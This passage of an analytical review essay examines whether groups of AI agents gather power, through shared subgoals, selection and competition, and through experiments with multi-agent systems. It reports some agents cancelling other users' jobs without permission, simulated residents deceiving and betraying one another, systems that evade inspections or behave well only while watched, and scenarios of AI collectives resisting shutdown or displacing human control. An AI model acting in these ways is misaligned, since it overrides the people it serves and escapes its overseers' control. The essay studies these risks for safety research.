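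Oberman's paper is about an AI that only gives advice, and the resource it gathers is the person's reliance on it. Under the paper's assumptions, following more of the advice never improves the outcome a person can guarantee themselves, and may worsen it. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy involves building up reliance when there are 16 rounds, but not when there are 15. We could similarly ask what outcome people who deal with a collective can guarantee themselves, whatever its members do. We wouldn't need to decide whether the collective has goals, but we would be assuming the worst possible combination of actions, which a divided collective may be unable to coordinate.

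### The subgoals everyone shares

Agents with unrelated goals may also find reasons to work together. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that large and varied groups will tend to cooperate on the same aims that worry people about single agents. It assumes that the agents' goals differ but don't conflict, so they gain from working together on any subgoal that helps them all. As more agents join, the group can achieve more, but only the most general subgoals remain useful to every member.

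Suppose that four agents share a computer system and join forces one at a time:

| Agent | Subgoals useful to it | Useful to everyone so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire monitor | Fire reports, satellite images, weather forecasts, computing time, administrator access | All five |
| Harvest forecaster | Soil samples, satellite images, weather forecasts, computing time, administrator access | Satellite images, weather forecasts, computing time, administrator access |
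| Delivery planner | Traffic data, weather forecasts, computing time, administrator access | Weather forecasts, computing time, administrator access |
| Novel translator | Dictionaries, computing time, administrator access | Computing time, administrator access |

None of the four has a final goal that involves controlling the system, but they can all agree on controlling it. In the classic argument, an agent is more likely to seek power if it plans further ahead and reasons better. Here, the pressure to seek power comes from the number and variety of agents.

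The list of shared subgoals can also shrink to nothing. If a fifth agent only has to read one form in ten seconds, it has no use for extra computing time or administrator access. The essay answers that large coalitions will form even if the whole group can't agree. That is plausible, but smaller coalitions can also pursue narrower aims. For example, the wildfire monitor and the harvest forecaster can buy satellite images together without asking the translator. So we can use the argument to predict which projects will attract the most helpers, but not to conclude that a group will spend most of its effort on them. The essay itself says that one version of the idea is trivial, another is false, and a useful version lies between them.

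It suggests that groups may prefer resources they can share without loss, such as administrator credentials, to ones they have to divide, such as money. Suppose the agents can work together to get either $1,000 or a password that would save each of them $200 worth of work. Four agents would choose the money, which would give them $250 each, but eight would choose the password, because their shares of the money would be only $125.

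This is also an exception to the rule that transfers cancel out. An agent that passes on a password still has it, unlike an agent that gives away $200. A group can therefore gain a lot of access from a single theft, because members can pass the password to each other. But if the password lets them take computing time from a limited supply, they are again competing for hours.

### Goals that no member has

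The shared-subgoal argument applies only if each member benefits. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that a group could come to pursue goals that none of its members has. They ascribe a goal to a group when this helps predict the group's behavior. For example, a termite colony seems to be trying to build a mound, even though no single termite seems to be.

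Their AI example is a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is meant only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together the bots subtly and systematically shift users' political views. This could happen if, say, angry posts from one party kept everyone online longer, while users tended to report the other party's posts. The bots would then steer people in a direction that no bot was aiming for. They would not necessarily gain power, though, since they might have no more control over the site than when they started.

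Hammond and colleagues also suggest that seeking power, preserving itself or competing with other groups could be useful to a collective even if its members could avoid these things or had no use for them. They say self-preservation could arise if agents come to rely on one another. In the team building an online shop, the page agent may not care whether it keeps running. But if it can't finish its work without the database agent, it has a reason to keep that agent running. If the dependence is mutual, each agent has a reason to protect the others, and the team may resist being broken up even if no member values its own survival.

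Hammond and colleagues give no such mechanism for power-seeking, and a benefit to the group doesn't explain why any member would pursue it. Either the members have to agree to act for the group, or some process such as selection has to favor groups whose members happen to act that way. They admit that this part of their report is speculative, and it covers the only one of their risks for which they had no case study. They mention simple robots that built structures together without a central plan, but in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

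### Obstacles to gathering power together

Conflicting goals are the most obvious obstacle to pooling resources. A very general resource is useful to every agent, so each may want to keep it for itself. One comment on the crowds essay points out that two agents that both want to rule alone have the same ambition but can't help each other achieve it. Agents may compete even when neither wants anything the other has. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that someone who only wants to survive may still seek power if others might attack and nobody else will retaliate. If ten agents each divert 100 machines from work to defense, the group has 1,000 fewer machines working and may be no safer.

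Agents in conflict can still cooperate against outsiders. Four agents that disagree about how to divide a computer's time could work together to get a second one. But they will cooperate only if they expect to gain more from the second computer than they lose by arguing over who uses it.

Even agents whose goals are fully compatible may each leave the work of gaining power to the others. Suppose that getting the administrator password would cost one agent $300, including the risk that the operator catches it and shuts it down. The password is worth $200 to each of the four agents, or $800 in total, but no agent will pay $300 to gain $200. Hammond and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which power is useful to the group but not worth pursuing for any one member. The agents could split the cost at $75 each if they could make sure that everyone paid. If the password were worth $350 to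 one of them, that agent would get it alone and the rest could benefit for free.

In the bidding experiment, an agent whose rival bids 0.1 can raise its own profit from 0.90 to about 1.21 by bidding 0.35, which reduces the rival's profit to about 0.34. Yao and colleagues found that agents put much less weight on the others' profits once any agent stopped cooperating, and as the last round approached. When the agents could see only the total of the bids, they did not reach the best outcome for the group. This kind of cooperation therefore depends on agents being able to see who is cheating.

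Reaching an agreement also costs money, and the cost can grow faster than the group. If every pair of agents has to negotiate, four agents need six negotiations and 100 agents need 4,950. At $10 per negotiation, the small group would pay $60 for its $800 gain from the password, while the large group would pay $49,500 for a gain of $20,000. So the larger and more varied groups that should care most about general resources may also be the least able to organize to get them.

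A shared database or a go-between makes this much cheaper. If 99 agents each negotiate only with the hundredth, the cost falls to $990. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had both a lead and a shared database. But a go-between strongly influences what the group agrees to, and may become its central planner.

Finally, some members may not want the group to gather power. Another comment on the crowds essay suggests that agents that understand and dislike the drift toward general subgoals have a reason to organize against it. The comment concedes that this resistance is more fragile than the drift, because other agents might organize against them in turn. But the people who build these agents could make it easier for them to resist.

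If a plan depends on secrecy, one member that objects may be able to stop it alone by reporting it. Suppose that each agent has an independent 5% chance of telling the operator about a stolen password. The chance that the secret is kept is 81% with four agents but only 0.6% with 100. Copies of one model give less protection than this, because if one is willing to stay silent, the others probably are too. Reporting also doesn't help when a group causes harm without planning to. No moderation bot could warn its operator that the group was changing people's politics unless something had made it look at the users' views as a whole.

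## How competition and selection can build up resources without any plan

Agents that want to gather power together have to agree on a plan, put resources into it, and often keep it secret. A group can also gain resources without doing any of this, and without any member looking ahead. If some members happen to gain more than others, and those members last longer or leave more copies, the group will come to consist mostly of systems that gain resources. This process, called selection, requires systems that differ, copies that resemble their originals, and differences that affect how many copies there are later.

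### Firms that survive without maximizing

Economists have long used this idea to explain which firms survive. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) argued that firms that make money survive and firms that lose it disappear, whatever their reasoning. Textbooks at the time described firms as choosing whatever brings the most profit. Alchian objected that a firm facing an uncertain future can't follow this rule, because each choice could lead to many different profits.

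Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be traveling a few days later, although none of them planned the trip. The same reasoning applies when wages rise. Even if every business owner says that higher wages won't change how many people they employ, firms that happen to use less labor will have lower costs and survive more often, so the average surviving firm will use less labor than before.

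Economists often say that competition makes firms behave as if they maximized profit. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, find support for an "as if" model in Alchian's work, because markets keep the firms that fit them best. An article on the economics website Econlib calls the as-if claim "absolutely false" and links its popularity to a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman. Alchian's own claim is weaker. To survive, a firm only has to make a profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners are slow. We can therefore predict from selection which way a population will move, but not that it will get as far as a planner would. A collective of AI systems could accumulate computing time as if it wanted it, and still miss most of the opportunities a planner would have taken.

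Long survival isn't good evidence of a plan either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If people start millions of AI agents and a few are still running years later, we can't conclude that those few tried to survive.

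### What a small difference in growth does

Suppose that two types of agent start with the same number of machines. Type A's holdings grow by 5% per period and type B's by 4%. After t periods, A's share of the total is:

A's share = 1 / (1 + (1.04/1.05)^t)

This comes to 72% after 100 periods and 99% after 500. The formula doesn't include A's goals. A might seek out machines, or it might just use less memory, so customers run more copies of it.

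A type can lose share and still gain machines. After 100 periods, B has 28% of the total but about 50 times as many machines as it started with. If the two types instead share a fixed supply of 1,000 machines, the operator has to scale both back proportionally each period to fit. The shares are the same, but B falls from 500 machines to 277 after 100 periods and to 8 after 500.

Other limits do change the shares:

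| Rule | A's share after 100 periods | After 500 periods |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, or a fixed total | 72% | 99% |
| Each type has to stop at 100 times its starting size | 66% | 50% |
| People shut down 1% of A's agents each period and remove their machines | 49% | 44% |
| People shut down 0.5% of A's agents each period and remove their machines | 61% | 91% |

With a ceiling on each type, A stops growing in period 95 and B catches up in period 118. Shutting down 1% of A each period cancels its advantage, because 1.05 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1.04. Shutting down half as many only delays the result. People who choose what to copy or delete can therefore reverse selection with a small effort, as long as they keep it up and can tell the two types apart.

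The length of a period matters as well. Five hundred periods take five centuries if each lasts a year, but about 16 months if developers update and redeploy their agents every day.

### Selection among AI systems

Selection may start during training. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that training tries out a huge number of policies and refines the ones that score well. Some of them might aim at gaining influence, and these would score well too, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Training could then keep such a policy even though nobody wanted it.

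Christiano did not know how often this would happen. It might be common, because many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals match what its designers intended. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it becomes sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Filtering out such systems can backfire. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get responsibility. Something similar can happen even if no system is cunning. Suppose 1,000 agents break a rule, and 500 of them leave evidence in the logs. Each inspection finds and removes 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. After two inspections, 5 of the first kind and 405 of the second are left, so most of the rule-breakers are gone, but almost all the remaining ones are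 hard to detect.

Christiano thinks the concern applies equally to "a whole economy of interacting agents", where engineers adjust automated companies by trial and error instead of a training algorithm adjusting one model. Selection explains how these influence-seeking policies become common, but they also understand the world and plan, so the classic single-agent argument still explains what they do next.

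*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies less on planning. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention (each version resembles earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). None of these requires DNA or even reproduction. Web browsers, for example, meet all three because companies keep the features that users like and copy popular ones from rivals.

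Hendrycks describes two hypothetical AI systems, one easy to switch off and one so tied into a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is likely to last longer, whether or not it tries to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" also has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes make more money, which gives competitors a reason to use such agents. Hendrycks concludes that selection will tend to favor selfish systems, meaning ones that spread their own information at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent.

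Selfishness in this sense doesn't always involve gathering power. In an appendix that contrasts instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence", Hendrycks notes that an agent that hoards resources can be less likely to spread than one that shares them with its offspring. Elephants evolve to be much smaller and less powerful in places without predators.

Selection can also punish gambles that look good on average. Suppose that an AI system exists in many copies. In a good year, copies that pursue their own aims triple in number, and in a bad year people shut all of them down. Copies that serve people neither grow nor shrink. If good and bad years are equally likely, then:

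- A line of entirely self-directed copies has the highest average growth, but dies out in its first bad year.
- A line of entirely aligned copies survives but never grows.
- A line that keeps a quarter of its copies self-directed grows by 50% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, which works out to about 6% a year.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Selection can favor a mixture of aligned and self-directed behavior, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. Under other conditions, selection favors no alignment at all. The model doesn't assume that AI systems care about people or decide to cooperate with them.

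### Pressure on companies and states

Selection can also act on the organizations that use AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin the others.

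Critch's main example is a "production web" of automated companies, which develops like this:

1. Companies buy AI assistants that recommend better business decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, including supervising staff.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others follow.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and similar industries trade with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without anything from outside the network.
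4. One of them develops an engineering assistant, which improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers.
5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can easily prove harm in court.
6. People realize that the companies are not serving their long-term interests. By then the facilities are well defended, and everyone depends on them for basic needs.
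7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but business moves to countries with looser rules. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production, no matter who provides it. Critch therefore recommends making competition less intense as well as making each AI system safer, since shutting down one company would not remove the competitive pressure.

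The last steps of this story are harder to believe than the earlier ones. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why their owners would let them use up the oxygen. Critch's companies run on opaque objectives left over from training, so the story partly assumes that the AI systems are already misaligned. If they still served their owners, a company could spend some of its income on keeping people alive. Suppose this slowed its growth to 4% a year, while a rival that started at the same size grew at 5%. After a century, the slower company would be 50 times its original size and hold 28% of the two companies' combined wealth. Competition would eliminate it quickly only if the difference in growth were much larger, the growth cycles were much shorter, or the rival could seize what it owned. Protecting the air is harder, because one company's restraint won't preserve the oxygen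 if the others keep using it up.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking". They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, other governments could end up in the same position, even if each AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

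Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems can also hold and spread ideas, an idea can do people more harm without dying out.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that keep people in charge to lose out to competitors that don't. They also expect each loss of human control to make the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it. A government could tax these companies to support everyone else, but people would then depend on the state just as it stopped needing them.

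They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the growth example, type B suffered relative disempowerment when the total could grow and absolute disempowerment when it was fixed. People are therefore most exposed where they compete with AI for things in limited supply, such as land and energy.

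This argument depends less on selection than it may seem to, because people can act on what they expect to happen. A manager who sees competitors automating can copy them before going bankrupt, and a voter can see where things are heading and object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted throughout. People could use their remaining influence to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same incentives will push companies to shape politics and public opinion, which makes resistance harder but doesn't rule it out.

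### How the predictions differ

Selection and instrumental convergence can both predict that a group's holdings will grow. They make different predictions about what happens when people interfere:

| What people do | An agent that plans to gain resources | Selection among systems that don't plan |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a new rule for next month | May prepare for it now | Nothing changes until the rule takes effect |
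| Block one way of gaining resources | Looks for another way at once | Another way spreads only if some system already uses it |
| Inspect the systems | May behave well only while someone is watching | Systems that inspectors tend to miss become more common |
| Stop rewarding a trait | Keeps pursuing its goal | The trait loses its advantage |

Suppose most pipelines in the data center that rewards pipelines for finishing more jobs happen to split their work into tiny jobs, which raises the count. The operator bans this, and those pipelines stop gaining machines. One pipeline, with a thousandth of the machines, happens to resubmit old jobs and still grows by 5% per period. It will take 142 periods to hold as many machines as all the others combined. On the day of the ban, an agent that wanted computing time could have thought of resubmitting old jobs.

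The production web would recover faster than this, because the alternatives already exist. If a regulator closes one automated company, competitors running similar software can take over its customers within weeks. They can do this without foreseeing the closure or wanting to defeat it, though from outside it may look like planned resistance. They would not necessarily get around a rule that applied to all of them.

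These differences are clear only when the systems under selection can't plan. Hendrycks expects selection to favor deception and power-seeking, and Christiano's influence-seeking policies are planners from the start. Selection alone gives no reason to expect strategic deception, but if even a few members of a collective can deceive people strategically, and this helps them spread, selection can turn them into the majority. If an engineer blocks one route and a new one that no system had used before appears within hours, the engineer has reason to look for a planner among the members.

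### When people choose what to copy

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as selection in the wild, but the results are very different. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think that AI development is more like domestication, and that buyers and developers may well select for docility.

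In the growth example, suppose agents that grab machines grow by 5% per period. Docile agents would grow by 4%, but buyers prefer them enough to raise their growth to 6%. The grabbing agents' share then falls from 50% to 28% after 100 periods and to less than 1% after 500.

Docile systems can accumulate resources. According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cattle have gained an enormous amount of land and feed but no power, because they can't decide how people use either. Similarly, a popular AI service could come to run on most of the world's computers and still stop when told to. So we can't tell who directs resources just from which type of system holds them.

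Docility toward an owner also doesn't protect other people, so human choice mostly protects those who are choosing. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army might select AI systems for being lethal. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, because "domesticated" means only that people control the copying. A company might want an agent that obeys its managers and takes everything it can from competitors.

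To choose well, people also need to see what a system is really like, and a system that understands how they select could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. They add that in a Darwinian version, deceit would have to build up over many generations without any designer stopping it. But selection never explains where a variant first comes from. Christiano's argument requires only that training produce a few influence-seeking policies, for whatever reason, and that filtering miss them. Boudry and Friederich are right that we can't determine from evolutionary theory whether training does this. They also accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in ways unrelated to natural selection.

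Another worry is that competition will force developers to choose dangerous systems. Competition doesn't always erode safety, though. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which has become much safer even though airlines compete, because passengers care about crashes and governments set standards. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer too. But a gradual transfer of influence to AI systems may be harder to notice than a plane crash, which hurts the airline and its customers. Much of the harm from such a transfer could fall on people who never bought an AI product.

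Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing time and money without human supervision, selection could favor systems that resist being switched off. They see this as a reason to keep people in control of copying. They also think that very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to selection. That would avoid the evolutionary problem but bring back the risks of a planner.

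### How much there is to select from

Selection is slow when nearly all systems are alike. If the faster-growing type starts as one machine in a thousand instead of half of them, and grows 5% per period against the other type's 4%, it needs about 720 periods to reach half of the total. If every system is the same in the relevant respect, selection can't change anything. Companies now sell one general model for many different jobs, so much of the variation in a collective may come from instructions, tools and stored notes. These can still affect how well an agent does, and users can copy them from one agent to another.

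The differences also have to last from one version to the next. Boudry and Friederich point out that developers often make large changes, redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas biological evolution mostly works through small changes passed from parents to offspring. If 1% of each type's copies turned into the other type every period, the faster-growing type would never rise much above 61% of the total.

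But borrowing can speed up selection when it mostly goes in one direction. Alchian's firms imitate what successful firms seem to have in common, and he treats imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. AI makes imitation easier. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) observes that companies can immediately copy a successful system into many organizations and build its components into other systems. If an aggressive bidding routine makes money, a developer can add it to a previously harmless agent, and the routine will spread faster than any one type of agent could grow.

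### What developers and buyers select for

Direct evidence is thin, but one case gives some support to both sides. Kulveit and colleagues describe how, in early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat developed a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data for later models. Other developers' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, could then slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The pattern had spread between companies without anybody copying the original model or wanting the behavior. But the behavior was also conspicuous and bad for business, so commercial developers noticed it and now usually select against it by modifying the models they sell.

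Buyers may reward AI systems for traits that cause less obvious problems. Kulveit and colleagues point to the rise of AI romantic partners, which offer patience and affection that people often can't get from one another. Hendrycks warns that rewarding systems for answers people approve of can favor those that say what people expect to hear. A flattering system is docile, and nobody has a strong reason to stop using it.

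*From Firms to Computation* notes that companies can often measure an AI system's performance more precisely than a person's. This precision helps them choose good systems, but it also favors whatever is easy to measure. Christiano's examples of this problem include reducing reported crime instead of actual crime, and increasing wealth on paper instead of real control over resources. Selection can also spread harmful traits along with useful ones. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), AI agents evolved undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward.

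The case for domestication is also weaker when AI systems do the choosing. Suppose a coordinating agent hires other agents for parts of a project and keeps rehiring the fastest ones. Those agents get more work, and their developers can afford to run more copies. The project's owner approved the coordinator but may never have looked at the agents it hires. If some of them finish faster because they take computing time from other users, the coordinator will favor them unless somebody has told it to check.

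## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Language-model agents can negotiate, form alliances and deceive one another, so groups of them are a better test of these arguments than the simple learning agents that Harris and Suo put on a grid. Most experiments with such groups measure something other than power-seeking, such as how well the agents share a budget. They still give some evidence about whether members seek power, whether a group acts like a power-seeking agent, and whether resources accumulate without any agent seeking them.

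### A town of agents with assigned values

The most direct test of power-seeking is the simulated town in *Human Values Matter*. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the residents, usually 25 at the start, for 50 or 100 simulated days. Each resident began with about eight units of cash and needed about one a day to stay alive. A resident could work in one of three factories, explore, give cash away, propose a factory merger, or pay to raise a new resident who would later hand over part of its wages. Residents could also attack their neighbors. A successful attacker eliminated the victim and took all its cash.

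The researchers told residents to embrace or reject one of ten values, such as power, tradition or benevolence, and compared them with residents given no instruction about values. GPT-5 then read the logs and counted how often seven kinds of behavior occurred. Attacks by starving residents counted as self-preservation, not power-seeking. Cooperation meant acting for mutual benefit, which could include planning a joint attack on someone else.

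The population collapsed quickly when every resident rejected benevolence or security, and stayed low when every resident embraced power. Embracing power correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for each). In one log, a power-minded resident invited a neighbor to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third resident, then attacked the neighbor. But embracing power also correlated with more cooperation (0.67), probably because allies are useful in a fight.

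Rejecting power also made the town more fragile. The estimated gap between the town's stable population and the level below which it tends to die out was about 19 residents with no assigned values, 11 when half the residents rejected power, and 5 when half rejected benevolence. Residents who rejected power were so opposed to hierarchy that they had little interest in expanding.

Outcomes changed abruptly when about a quarter of residents rejected benevolence, and when about three-quarters embraced power. These thresholds are rough, because each came from three runs that started with 15 residents. But they suggest that testing one agent at a time could miss how a mixed group will behave.

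This is evidence about individual members seeking power. Attacks only moved cash between residents, and the experiment had no single-agent comparison. The main measure was how many residents were alive, which doesn't show whether the survivors' combined wealth rose or fell.

The rules also made aggression attractive. An attacker lost nothing if the attack failed, and its chance of success was 73% if it was one unit richer than its target and 95% if it was three units richer. The prompt told residents that more cash would help them win attacks. It also told them, in capital letters, not to act out of character, and a power-minded resident's character was to pursue dominance. So the experiment shows that GPT-4o will act domineering when prompted to and rewarded for it by the game, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do otherwise.

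Food was also scarce by design. The 25 residents eat 25 units a day but produce only about 17 if they split evenly among the three factories. By the formula, merging everything into one factory would raise output to almost 25. The town therefore needed mergers to feed everyone, yet GPT-5's instructions listed pushing for mergers to control wages as an example of power-seeking.

### When agents share a limited supply

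In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write game-playing programs for users who wanted either a selfish or a collective-minded strategy. The programs then played in groups of 4 to 256, with no way to communicate.

In one game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, for 20 rounds. The stock starts at four units per player, and in each round a player takes either an equal share of it or half that share. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes half, but if everyone takes a full share, nothing is left to grow back. Players who all take half until the last round, then a full share, end up with 42 units each, while players who all take a full share in the first round get four.

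Holding back is harder to sustain in a large group. A single player who takes a full share doubles its harvest for that round. This leaves the stock at 84% of its full size in the next round in a group of four, but at 99% in a group of 64, where taking more has little visible effect on the stock.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the groups did this well, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

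| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in something that benefits everyone | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing enough to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. Some groups of four happened to contain only collective-minded players, who did so well that others copied them.

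The study compared the groups' results with the best possible total, not with a single agent's result. It is relevant to accumulation without a plan because grabbing spread through imitation, even though nobody was trying to spread it. But the groups ended up poorer. Selection can favor members that take more while leaving the collective with less, so the multiplication of a group's greediest members doesn't show that the group is gaining resources.

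*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more capable agents shared a resource less well when it was scarce. Seven devices, each with a very small language model (GPT-2, Pythia or OPT), repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Johnson measured how often too many tried to use it at once. When there was room for fewer than half the devices, groups with varied models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group did. These groups almost never overloaded it when there was plenty of room.

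The comparison is less damning to sophisticated devices than the paper's title suggests. The simplest devices flipped coins that Johnson had set to the ideal rate, the number of places divided by the number of devices. With one place for seven devices, that rate produces an overload 26% of the time. Ordinary 50-50 coins would produce one 94% of the time, slightly more than the 91.5% Johnson found for the most sophisticated group. So the coin-flippers did well because Johnson had matched their coins to the scarcity of the resource, not because they were simple.

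Johnson also says that some individuals profit greatly while the system fails. In that most sophisticated group, devices that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84% of rounds. But a device also won by staying away when the resource was overloaded, and nearly all of these wins must have come that way. The devices weren't accumulating anything. They sorted themselves into opposing "tribes", but through a mechanism that Johnson had programmed from outside. Johnson adds that larger commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game, which is better evidence that capability alone doesn't solve the problem.

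### Agents working for different users

The games leave out most of what a real assistant does. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used more realistic tasks and much better models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In each of 77 scenarios, several users wanted things that they could not all have. Either one agent, called the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Opus 5 when the separate agents could send messages:

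| Task | Separate agents | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a computing budget | 4 to 16 | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Get code changes approved before a deadline | 4 | Value of approved changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Book urgent patients into a full clinic | 17 to 52 | Patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

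In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

In the computing budget experiment, individual agents did something close to power-seeking. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another user's job without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Agents running on Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and those on Opus 5 never did. Nobody had told the agents to be selfish, so this result is more informative than the attacks in the simulated town. However, runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so some agents may have sensibly dropped a less important job. The total budget was also fixed, so a takeover could only move computing resources between users.

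The groups as a whole did not behave like power-seeking agents. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also used more of their computing budget on jobs they never finished, which an agent seeking more computing power would be unlikely to do.

Many of the failures had ordinary causes, such as unread messages. When agents planned meals and trips, the user's request was almost always sent to the agent that was about to pay, but it was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues added a check that stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases, agents honored the request in 73% of them with the check and 46% without it.

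Adding a team lead worked best for the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With this lead, Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator. But a lead that controls the budget also makes the group more like the single agent in the classic argument.

### Leaving safety to someone else

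Agents can also fail together when they all have the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test cases already brings the average to $1,445.

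With the strongest models, single agents caught far more cases than teams did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behavior alone or in one kind of team therefore did not reliably predict its behavior in another kind of team.

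In the sepsis teams, a project manager divided the software into eight parts, and each of eight coders wrote one. The coders tended to work only on their own part. Compared with single agents, teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviors, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

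That result probably overstates how much the behaviors explain. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the number of patients each program missed before it labeled the behaviors from the transcripts. They required it to back each label with a quotation, but those numbers could still have affected what it looked for.

Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only sometimes. The most reliable fix was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. A similar combination worked best for teams writing consulting proposals. Anthropic had earlier found that teams in this setting produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents.

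This shows how easily we could mistake an accident for a group's goal, though none of it is power-seeking. A team that misses 16 more sepsis patients saves $56,000 on treatment. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the team valued money over lives, but the transcripts mostly show coders who never checked. The same habit of staying within an assigned task could also make a team less likely to go after resources it wasn't asked to get, though Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this.

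### How influence concentrates

Influence can accumulate in a group even if every agent starts out the same. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 agents doing coding, planning and reasoning tasks. All agents in a group used the same model, prompt and tools. Across more than 1.5 million interactions, the researchers tracked which statements the agents revised, contradicted, combined or passed on.

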